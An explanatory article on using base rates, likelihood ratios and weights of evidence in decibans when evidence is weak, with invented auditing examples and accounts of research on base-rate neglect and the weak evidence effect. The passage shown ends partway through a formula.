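# How to use base rates and priors when evidence is too weak for human judgement to gauge

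## What weak evidence is and how it changes a probability

Weak evidence is an observation that is only slightly more or less likely if a claim is true than if it is false. It should change a person's opinion of the claim, but by too little for anyone to judge by feel. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the new odds instead. The person starts with the odds that similar claims have been true, estimates how many times as likely the observation is if this claim is true as if it is false, and multiplies the two.

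Suppose an auditor is checking a pile of invoices. The hypothesis, H, is the claim she is assessing, here that a particular invoice is fraudulent. The evidence, E, is an observation that bears on H, here that the invoice amount is a round number. The base rate is how often claims of this kind are true in a relevant group of cases, which statisticians call the reference class. If 1 in 100 of last year's invoices from similar suppliers was fraudulent, the base rate is 1%. The auditor's prior is the probability she gives H before considering E, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. If she has no other information, she uses the base rate as her prior.

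### From counting cases to Bayes' rule

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. Round amounts appear on 60% of the fraudulent invoices and 50% of the honest ones, so 60 fraudulent invoices and 4,950 honest ones have round amounts. The probability that an invoice with a round amount is fraudulent is therefore 60 out of 5,010, or about 1.2%, up from 1% for all invoices.

Alan Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that long stayed secret, reached the general rule by the same kind of count. Using figures he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", he supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two in three of those men die in bed, and that only one in four of the others do. Men who die in bed of heart failure then make up 1/5 × 2/3 = 2/15 of the total, and men who die in bed of something else make up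 4/5 × 1/4 = 3/15. The odds on heart failure for a man who died in bed are therefore 2 to 3, so learning that he died in bed doubles the probability from 20% to 40%.

Odds make the structure of these calculations easier to see. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p). A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and 50% to odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

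The derivation, which the physicist D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, sets out for readers without much mathematics, needs only the product rule. The probability that two things both hold is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Write P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. The probability that H and E both hold then has two equal expressions:

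P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same goes for the case where H is false:

P(E) × P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. Turing called it the factor, and many statisticians now call it the Bayes factor. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which the University of Dundee's *Updating odds*, part of a forensic science textbook, shows by putting 1 into the formula.

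How common the evidence is does not, by itself, affect how much it changes a probability. Evidence with a 60% chance of appearing if a hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and so does evidence whose chances are six in a million and five in a million. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good thought this a practical advantage in court, where the two probabilities are often too small for anyone to judge but their ratio is easier to judge.

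The formula also helps people avoid confusing P(E | H) with P(H | E), a common mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the auditor's pile, 60% of fraudulent invoices have round amounts, but only 1.2% of invoices with round amounts are fraudulent.

### The same pattern from two starting points

The auditor's prior odds are 1/99. Multiplying them by the ratio of 1.2 gives posterior odds of 1.2/99, which is a probability of 1.2/100.2, or just under 1.2%. If a colleague finds the same pattern in an invoice from a pile where half are fraudulent, because the supplier was already under suspicion, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 54.5%. The same evidence raises the auditor's probability by about a fifth of a percentage point and the colleague's by about four and a half points.

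At the 1% base rate, about 50 of the first auditor's 5,010 round-amount invoices would be fraudulent, and 60 are. If her colleague also has 10,000 invoices, 5,500 of them have round amounts. At the 50% base rate, 2,750 of those would be fraudulent, and 3,000 are. The pattern picks out fraud equally well in both piles, but the first contains very little fraud to pick out. For a ratio close to 1, the probability moves by roughly p(1 − p) times the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. At 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 1% it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The change is also small near 100%, where a ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 99% only to about 99.2%.

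In relative terms, though, the lower probability rose more. The first auditor's probability of fraud increased by nearly a fifth and the colleague's by an eleventh. An increase of a fifth can matter to someone who checks a hundred thousand invoices a year, even though the probability for any single invoice still rounds to 1%.

At low probabilities, odds and probability are nearly equal, so multiplying the base rate by the likelihood ratio is usually enough. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a disorder with a prior of 1 in 15,000 and an eye sign that is ten times as likely in people who have the disorder as in people who don't. A ratio of 10 is far stronger evidence than the auditor's pattern, yet the posterior is only about 1 in 1,500. In a toy problem from D'Agostini, drawing a white ball from a box has a ratio of 13. That raises a hypothesis from 50% to 93%, but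 it raises one that started at 13 to 1 against only to 50%.

Changing a probability by the same number of percentage points can take very different amounts of evidence. D'Agostini compares two sets of events, each spaced six percentage points apart. Events at 44%, 50% and 56% would surprise people about equally, but among events at 1%, 7% and 13%, the first would be a real surprise. Raising a probability from 50% to 56% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, while raising it from 1% to 7% takes a ratio of about 7.5.

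### Weight of evidence and the deciban

Good objected for a related reason to philosophers who measured evidence by subtracting the prior from the posterior. A gain of 0.25 can take a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.75 to complete certainty, which are hardly the same achievement, and starting from 0.9 it is impossible. He used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead, under the name weight of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule into a sum:

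log of posterior odds = log of prior odds + weight of evidence

On this scale, a given pattern produces the same shift from any starting point. Independent pieces of evidence add up, and evidence against H counts as negative. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) keeps Good's definition and credits him with showing that no other measure both adds across independent observations and respects the likelihood principle. That principle holds that data bear on hypotheses only through how probable the data are under each hypothesis.

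The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about weight of evidence as a logarithm in 1878, although I. J. Good thought he used only a special case. Turing came to the idea independently in 1940 or 1941. Good, who had been Turing's statistical assistant, credits him in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) with being the first to see the value of naming the unit. A ban is a factor of ten in the odds, named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the codebreakers' worksheets. A deciban, named by analogy with the decibel, is a tenth of a ban and multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, about 1.26. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the unit was practical because sums are easier to compute than products and the factor of ten simplified the arithmetic. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, about three decibans.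 As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, each observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit, whatever the current odds.

| Weight of evidence (decibans) | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 1% becomes | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12% | 52.9% |
| 0.8 (the auditor's pattern) | 1.2 | 1.20% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.26% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.98% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.10% | 76.0% |
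| 10 | 10 | 9.17% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 100 | 50.3% | 99.0% |

A probability of 1% is almost exactly 20 decibans below even odds, so the round amount raises the auditor's estimate from about −20 to about −19.2 decibans. It raises her colleague's from 0 to 0.8. Good thought the smallest change that human intuition can perceive was about this size, a deciban or half-deciban.

Turing's example of the man who died in bed shows how to add up evidence. Death in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure. Turing included two more invented facts, that the man's father died of heart failure (3.8 decibans) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 decibans). The three facts total 18.1 decibans. Prior odds of 1 to 4 equal −6 decibans, which brings the sum to 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour. Adding the decibans is valid only if the facts are independent given the cause of death. Among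 men who died of heart failure, and also among men who died of other causes, those who slept on the ground floor must be no more likely to have died in bed than the rest.

The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently. In his sense, weight grows with the total amount of evidence, whichever way the evidence points. A large set of documents whose evidence cancels out has great weight in Keynes's sense but none in Good's.

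### Weak evidence, no evidence and evidence of unknown strength

Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A throw that is not a six has a probability of 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair. The ratio is 0.8, or about one deciban against loading, so the evidence is weak, but we can calculate exactly how weak. The colour of the table has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence at all. Now suppose the die's owner seems nervous. This may well be relevant, but nobody has figures on how often the owners of loaded and fair dice seem nervous. The ratio might be 3, or 0.9. Using 1 would assume that nervousness is irrelevant, which nobody has shown either.

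Forensic scientists have rules for these cases. Under the guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024), experts should report a ratio of 1 as giving no assistance on the issue. An expert who cannot assign a ratio, for instance for lack of knowledge, may not evaluate the finding. The guideline's illustrative scale labels ratios from 2 to 10 "weak support". It has no row between 1 and 2, where the auditor's 1.2 falls, although readers are asked to treat the scale as a continuum. In medicine, the American Academy of Family Physicians' guide *Likelihood Ratios* describes a ratio between 1 and 2 as a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of disease.

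ENFSI also warns that a court told of weak support for one proposition may take it as support for the other. The auditor's invoice is very slightly more likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random, but a manager who hears that the evidence of fraud is weak could make the same mistake and conclude that the invoice is less likely than most to be fraudulent.

People say "no evidence" both when nobody has looked and when somebody has looked and found nothing. ENFSI counts the absence of a result as a finding, and the auditor should too. Amounts that are not round appear on 40% of fraudulent invoices and 50% of honest ones, a ratio of 0.8, so seeing one lowers her probability of fraud from 1% to about 0.8%, while the probability for an invoice she has not read stays at 1%.

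### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is simple, but the two probabilities that make up the ratio can be hard to choose. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains that the rule removes subjectivity from how people update their probabilities, but not from the probabilities they start with. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) reports that some forensic scientists feel able to give a number only when they can trace it to hard data. The paper also repeats a warning from thirty years earlier that agreeing to use likelihood ratios does not settle which probabilities to put in them.

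The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is strong. D'Agostini takes a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and lets the prior odds range from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. The posterior then lies between 99.9% and 99.999%, so for most purposes the disagreement about the prior no longer matters. With a ratio of 1.2, the same priors give posteriors from about 11% to about 92%. The base rate deserves more care when the evidence is weak because the posterior then depends almost entirely on it.

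The ratio is just as sensitive to small errors. The auditor's 1.2 assumes that the pattern appears in 60% of fraudulent invoices and 50% of honest ones. If the figure for honest invoices is 55%, the ratio drops to 1.09. At 60% the pattern is no evidence either way, and at 65% it counts in the supplier's favour. An auditor who can't look up both percentages in good records has to estimate them from experience to within a few points, which may take finer judgement than anybody has.

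## Choosing the base rate to start from

A ratio of 1.2 moves the auditor's probability so little that almost all of her answer comes from the base rate she starts with. To find one, she lists the groups of past cases that the invoice belongs to and looks up the rate of fraud in each. Then she weighs how closely each group resembles the invoice against how many cases it contains. Suppose the next invoice, again for a round amount, comes from a cleaning firm that the company first hired three months ago. Her records, invented like the earlier ones, show these rates:

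| Reference class | Invoices | Fraudulent | Base rate | After a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 40,000 | 400 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Cleaning firms | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Suppliers in their first year | 400 | 12 | 3% | 3.6% |
| Cleaning firms in their first year | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that round amounts are equally informative in every group.

### One invoice with two base rates

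The auditor could defend starting from 0.5%, because cleaning is a simple, cheap service that leaves little room for padding a bill, or from 3%, because nobody has checked new suppliers yet. The sixfold difference between these rates is 7.9 decibans in the odds, while the round amount adds only 0.8. She would need ten independent patterns of that strength to make up the difference. If she spent an afternoon refining the likelihood ratio for the round amount from 1.2 to 1.25, the posterior for a first-year supplier would rise from 3.6% to 3.7%.

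The invoice belongs to two groups whose fraud rates differ by more than small samples can explain. With 10 frauds in 2,000 invoices, the usual 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.3% to 0.9%, and with 12 in 400 it runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

First-year cleaning firms fit the invoice best, but there are only 20 cases. If the true rate of fraud among them were 14%, an auditor would still see 20 honest invoices in a row about one time in twenty. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the same trade-off for an insurer estimating the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way. Accepting some differences gives the insurer more cases, but the death rate then depends on which differences it accepts.

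A narrow group's base rate replaces a broad group's only when the narrow rate is well established. Bar-Hillel's *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977) gives the example of a car accident in one quarter of a city. If investigators know what share of the taxis in that quarter are blue, they can use it instead of the citywide share. If they have only an estimate for the quarter, the citywide share is still relevant.

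The auditor can also use both groups at once by starting from the 1% rate for all invoices and treating each group as evidence. The odds of fraud are about half the overall odds among cleaning firms and about three times the overall odds among first-year suppliers. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/99 by both factors gives a probability of about 1.5%, which the round amount raises to 1.8%. This works only if cleaning firms are as likely as other suppliers to be new, both among fraudulent invoices and among honest ones. If she has reason to doubt that, she can keep 0.6% and 3.6% as separate answers and check whether she would treat the invoice differently under each.

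### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the auditor's difficulty the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many groups, its probability changes with the group, and often nothing in the data singles out one group as correct. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main views of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many people think it affects only the frequentist view, on which a probability is a rate in some series of cases. Someone who calls her 1% a personal opinion still has to decide which facts about the invoice to base it on.

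Roth and Tolbert use a rodeo to illustrate the problem of choosing a base rate. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians.

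These counts happen to give an answer, although the example is meant to have none. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be both a scout and a Canadian, which means Alfred paid. Nobody could work this out from the three percentages alone, which is a good reason to write down the counts behind every base rate.

Some reference classes are plainly worse than others. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at a Washington club where a woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, as Franklin was, and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin, a member, did not. The woman chose her reference class by race, the feature she noticed first, and ignored his clothes, which showed that he wasn't an attendant.

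The problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert point out that when two methods often disagree, the cases where they disagree form their own reference class, and the outcomes in that class will count against at least one method. Suppose one auditor gives every new cleaning firm's invoice a 0.5% chance of fraud and another gives it 3%. Over the next 500 such invoices, the first expects two or three frauds and the second expects 15. The records will then show whose estimate was further off, but not the probability of fraud for any single invoice.

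### When there are few past cases

If the auditor took the rate for first-year cleaning firms literally, she would start from 0%, and no evidence could ever change her mind, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If a claim has turned out true in s of n past cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of

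(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next invoice is fraudulent as the number of past frauds plus one, divided by the number of past invoices plus two. If none of 20 past invoices was fraudulent, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. If none of 1,000 was, it is about 0.1%, and with no past invoices it is 1/2.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if you start by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the records, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. Treating all rates as equally likely is a poor starting point for fraud, because nobody thinks a 70% fraud rate is as likely as a 1% rate. The auditor's 4.5% is higher than the rate in any group she has records for because the formula adds an imaginary case of fraud.

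She can do better by using real cases from a broader group in place of imaginary ones. Welsh and Navarro (2007), in *Seeing is Believing*, give a formula for combining an old sample with a new one when each old case is worth only a fraction t of a new one:

(t × old positives + new positives) / (t × old cases + new cases)

This is Laplace's rule when t is 1 and the old sample is one positive in two cases. The auditor has 380 invoices, 12 of them fraudulent, from first-year suppliers that are not cleaning firms. If she thinks each is a quarter as informative about new cleaning firms as an invoice from one of those firms, t is 1/4 and the estimate is 3/115, or 2.6%. The estimate is 3% if t is 1, and 1.5% if t is 1/20. She has to choose t by judgement, but all three estimates are more believable than 0% or 4.5%.

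### How people neglect base rates

People who have found a base rate often fail to use it once they have something specific to look at. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, showed 171 people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told one group that the descriptions came at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group that the set held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was of Jack, a careful man whose hobbies were carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

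The design works even if nobody knows how strong Jack's hobbies are as evidence. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so the second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the first group's. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the second group's odds were only about 1.2 times as high.

A worthless description made people drop a base rate that they otherwise used correctly. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a description of a man called Dick that contained nothing to help tell an engineer from a lawyer, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. With no description at all, the median answers matched the base rates the two groups had been given, 30% and 70%. After reading about Dick, both groups answered 50%.

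People neglect base rates even when they distrust the other evidence. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student, Tom W., supposedly based on a test in which people interpret ambiguous pictures. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the graduate students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field out of nine 23% of the time.

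Bar-Hillel argues that people neglect base rates because they rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore all but the most relevant item. Her main example is a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%, but the most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. People still tended to answer with the witness's accuracy when the witness was much less accurate. For a witness who is right only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the correct answer is about 21%.

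To test the explanation, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers and changed the story so that the base rate seemed to concern the case itself. Two motors run a pumping station, and one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right four times in five points to the other motor. The median estimate of the chance that the device was right was 40%, close to the correct 41%. People did less well on her other rewritten problems. The median over all of them was 60%, and the most common answer was still 80%, which ignores the base rate. Making a base rate look relevant therefore reduces the neglect but doesn't eliminate it.

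A person who seems to ignore a base rate may not believe it, and most experiments don't check for this. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) therefore had people report their own priors. Each participant set eleven sliders to show how likely it was that a bag held 0% red chips, 10% red chips and so on, then saw four red chips and one blue, and set the sliders again. The researchers estimated how much of their own prior each person used the second time. About half of the 107 people used almost none of it, and 18% used nearly all of it.

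The average prior in that experiment was close to flat, and ignoring a flat prior does no harm. But Howe and colleagues also showed different participants a sharply peaked prior, and 39% ignored it while only 3% gave it nearly full weight. In a third experiment, they compared people who had to supply a prior with people who saw a similar one on the screen. The share who ignored the prior fell from 44% to 26%, which gives some support for writing the base rate down before looking at the pattern.

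Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a much wider range of problems than earlier researchers had. They found one group of people who almost entirely ignored the base rate and another who almost entirely took it into account. So even if people use about half of the base rate on average, hardly anyone may do so individually.

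### When a base rate deserves less weight

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned them from experience or can think of them as counts. He also objected to judging people wrong by Bayes' rule without checking whether its assumptions held or what those people were trying to do. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, so a sensible person might give them less weight.

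The two sides disagree less about the facts than it sounds. The difference between Kahneman and Tversky's 50% and 55% was statistically significant, so their participants did use the base rate, though far too little. Bordalo et al., in *How People Use Statistics*, add that people's mistakes change even between versions of the same problem, and that nobody has a single explanation. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, accepts much of his critique but defends laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard.

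Welsh and Navarro tested whether people discount base rates for good reasons. They asked 20 people to imagine surveying an alien planet and to combine an earlier sample with a new one. Sometimes the earlier sample was recent, local and collected by the participant, and sometimes it was out of date, from elsewhere and collected by somebody else. People gave the more doubtful sample less weight in all 12 comparisons. In the fitted model, an observation from a doubtful earlier sample counted about a quarter as much as a new one.

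That is reasonable behaviour, though the model is based on only 14 of the participants. The same people also made a mistake that distrust doesn't justify. The weight they gave a sample grew with the logarithm of its size, so 200 observations counted for less than twice as much as 20. Someone who judges this way will underweight a base rate drawn from thousands of cases.

Koehler makes a good point about unstable base rates, but it doesn't justify moving to 50%, as people did when judging Dick. Doubt about a base rate is no reason to think the probability is near 50%. Suppose the auditor learns that her 1% comes from old records, and now thinks the current rate is equally likely to be 0.5%, 1% or 3%. The average of the three is 1.5%, which is still far from 50%.

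The auditor might also decline to average them. The philosopher Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, complained that Koehler paid too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability. Levi also thought a probability judgement could be indeterminate. On that view, the auditor could reasonably answer "between 0.5% and 3%", which philosophers call an imprecise credence.

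### How weak support can lower confidence

The economists Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, worked out what follows if a person uses new evidence correctly but gives her prior too little weight. In their model,

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio

where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Setting α to 1 would give Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means ignoring the prior completely. In decibans, the person multiplies her prior by α before adding the weight of the new evidence. That always pulls the prior towards even odds.

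An earlier analysis by Benjamin, pooling 14 papers on experiments with coloured balls and similar devices, put α at 0.61. With that value, the model gives the following results:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Posterior with α = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2 | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 4.6% |

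A person who is 90% sure of something and then sees slight evidence in its favour ends up 82% sure. The evidence adds 0.8 decibans, but she loses 3.7 of her original 9.5 decibans when she updates. Confidence falls whenever the likelihood ratio is smaller than the prior odds raised to the power 1 − α. Here that threshold is 9^0.39, or about 2.4. Benjamin and colleagues prove that weak enough supporting evidence lowers confidence from any prior above 50%, and that any supporting evidence short of proof lowers confidence if the prior is high enough.

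The last row of the table shows the same error. An amount that isn't round is mild evidence that an invoice is honest, but an auditor who underweights her base rate becomes more suspicious after seeing it.

Benjamin and colleagues found signs that people give base rates too little weight in an experiment that Griffin and Tversky published in 1992. Participants heard that a coin had a 90% chance of being biased towards heads, landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of being equally biased towards tails. Six heads in ten spins is 2.25 times as likely with the heads bias as with the tails bias, so it should raise the probability of a heads bias to 95%. The median answer was 70%. With five heads, which favours neither bias, it was 60%. Participants also gave the spins too little weight, but that separate error can't explain the drop, because someone who ignored the spins entirely would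 have stayed at 90%.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the figures are medians without standard errors and α varied a good deal between conditions. In the six pooled papers whose participants had money at stake, α averaged 0.43, which means more neglect.

The error can also compound. Benjamin and colleagues assume that each new belief becomes the next prior, which the person then underweights too. In eight experiments where people revised their estimates after every sample, the underweighting was milder, with an average α of 0.88. But if that value held at low probabilities, ten uninformative observations in a row would still take the auditor from 1% to about 22%. She can prevent this by recording the base rate and each likelihood ratio separately and recalculating from the original odds every time, so that a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

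## Estimating what a pattern is worth, including how it was found

To get each likelihood ratio in her records, the auditor first estimates how often the pattern appears on fraudulent invoices, then how often it appears on honest ones. She writes down both estimates before dividing the first by the second.

Suppose she notices that a supplier's invoice numbers run 101, 102, 103 without a gap, as though it had no other customers. In the company's fraud file, 12 of 20 fraudulent invoices came from suppliers with unbroken numbering. She then pulls 200 honest invoices from firms of a similar size and finds that 90 of them did too. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the pattern is only 1.3 times as common among fraudulent invoices as among honest ones.

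People skip the second number, partly because it takes extra work to find. Companies keep files on the frauds they have caught, but few keep records of honest suppliers' habits. The statistician Richard Gill describes a serious example in *There to care; not to kill* (2026), a paper on nurses convicted of killing patients. Criminologists have drawn up lists of warning signs to help hospitals spot nurses who kill patients, mostly from press reports and judgments about nurses already convicted. Those sources can show how many convicted nurses had a given trait, but not how many other nurses have it. The first number is doubtful too, because courts later overturned some of the convictions.

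An auditor without records of honest cases can list the innocent ways a pattern could arise and guess how common each one is. The second number, the probability of the pattern if H is false, has to account for all of them, because H is false in each.

### Counting the search as part of the evidence

The evidence includes both the pattern and how someone came to notice it. Gill's example is the three-door problem. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens the third door to show that the car isn't there. Suppose the host knows where the car is and always opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. He then opens the third door half the time if the car is behind the first and every time if it is behind the second, which gives a ratio of 2 in favour of the second door. If he instead opens one of the other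 two doors at random and happens not to find the car, the contestant sees the same thing, but the probability of seeing it is one half whether the car is behind the first door or the second, so the ratio is 1.

Searching through many features has a similar effect. Suppose an auditor chooses one feature before looking at an invoice. It has a 50% chance of appearing if the invoice is fraudulent and a 10% chance if it is honest, so finding it gives a ratio of 5. Now suppose a colleague instead checks 20 independent features, including the auditor's. The other 19 each have a 10% chance of appearing whether or not the invoice is fraudulent. He reports only that at least one of the 20 appeared.

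If the invoice is honest, the chance that none appears is 0.9^20, or 0.122, so the chance of at least one is 0.878. If the invoice is fraudulent, the chance that none appears is 0.5 × 0.9^19, or 0.068, so the chance of at least one is 0.932. The ratio is 0.932 / 0.878, or about 1.06. From a base rate of 1%, her colleague's report raises the probability of fraud to 1.06%, whereas the feature she chose in advance would have raised it to 4.8%.

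| Features searched | At least one appears if H is true | At least one appears if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 81% | 65% | 1.24 |
| 20 | 93% | 88% | 1.06 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 1.002 |

Knowing which feature the colleague found may not help. Suppose he names one at random from those that appeared. If nobody knew beforehand which of the 20 features fraud would affect, each was equally likely to be the informative one, and the ratio is still 1.06. If the auditor already had good reason to single out the feature he names, she can use the full ratio of 5. A reason she thinks of after hearing his answer doesn't count, because she could probably have found one for any of the 20.

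She learns more by counting the features that appeared. An honest invoice should have about two of the 20 by chance. If she doesn't know which feature matters, finding one gives a ratio of 0.78, which is slight evidence of honesty. Two gives 1, three gives 1.2 and five gives 1.7. She can also recover the feature's full value as evidence by checking it on invoices that nobody has searched.

People often fail to notice a search because nobody set out to do one. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that eight or more fall on one particular day is below 1%, but the chance that some day has eight or more is over 93%. Someone who asks about a date only because it was busy has in effect searched all 365 days.

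### When somebody else chooses the evidence

Informants also search for evidence, and they usually want the listener to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose a former employee of the new cleaning firm, who has seen all its books and wants the auditor to find fraud, tells her that it bills in round amounts. If she had seen a round amount on an invoice she picked herself, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. But if the firm were committing fraud, he would probably have stronger evidence to offer. Say there is a 5% chance that this would be his best argument if the firm were guilty and a 30% chance if it were innocent. The ratio is then 1/6, and his tip lowers her estimate of the probability of fraud from the 3% base rate for first-year suppliers to about 0.5%.

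The weak evidence effect occurs when an argument for a claim makes people believe the claim less. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman studied it in 2011 with questions about whether public policies would work, and attributed it to a bias in how people think of alternative hypotheses. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins built a game called the Stick Contest to test another explanation, that the effect comes from how listeners reason about the informant.

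In the game, a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

How much a stick is worth depends on how the contestant chose it. Assume that every whole length from one to nine inches is equally likely. Before seeing any stick, the judge should give a 47% chance to an average above five inches, and almost 7% to an average of exactly five. These are the correct probabilities after the contestant who wants "longer" shows one stick:

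| Stick shown | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A six-inch stick is above average, so it is mild evidence for "longer" if it was picked at random. If it is the longest, the other four are all six inches or shorter, and the five sticks are very unlikely to average more than five inches. Even an eight-inch stick, if it is the longest, should barely change the judge's initial estimate.

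Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people which stick from an example set they expected a contestant to show. The same people then acted as judges and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Two thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When they saw a weak one, an inch from the midpoint, their average answer was 34.7, so it counted against the contestant who showed it. Among the other third, the average was 50.1.

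Neglecting the base rate can also make weak supporting evidence lower a person's confidence, but it pulls beliefs towards 50%, so it can't explain why people who started near the middle went down to 35%. The experiment's designers acknowledge that they didn't control what people expected of the contestants, so the two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation. The difference between the groups is still better evidence than a statistical comparison of several models, which also favoured the one based on people's expectations, but only by about three points on a score with a standard error of about nine.

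Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied the same inference in a reference letter. They showed 95 students at Cardiff University James's application to study mathematics, and asked how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the university should accept him. Some then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". For one group this remark came from the mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout his A-level course, and for another it came from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read the teacher's detailed praise of his mathematics before the remark.

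The remark lowered James's ratings when it was all the teacher had written, but raised them when it followed the praise. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. The readers were responding to what the teacher had left out. One explained, "He left out lots of information about his ability."

Harris and colleagues put this into Bayes' rule by treating silence as a third possible report, alongside "he is good at maths" and "he is not". Silence counts against James whenever

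P(silence | good at maths) < P(silence | not good at maths)

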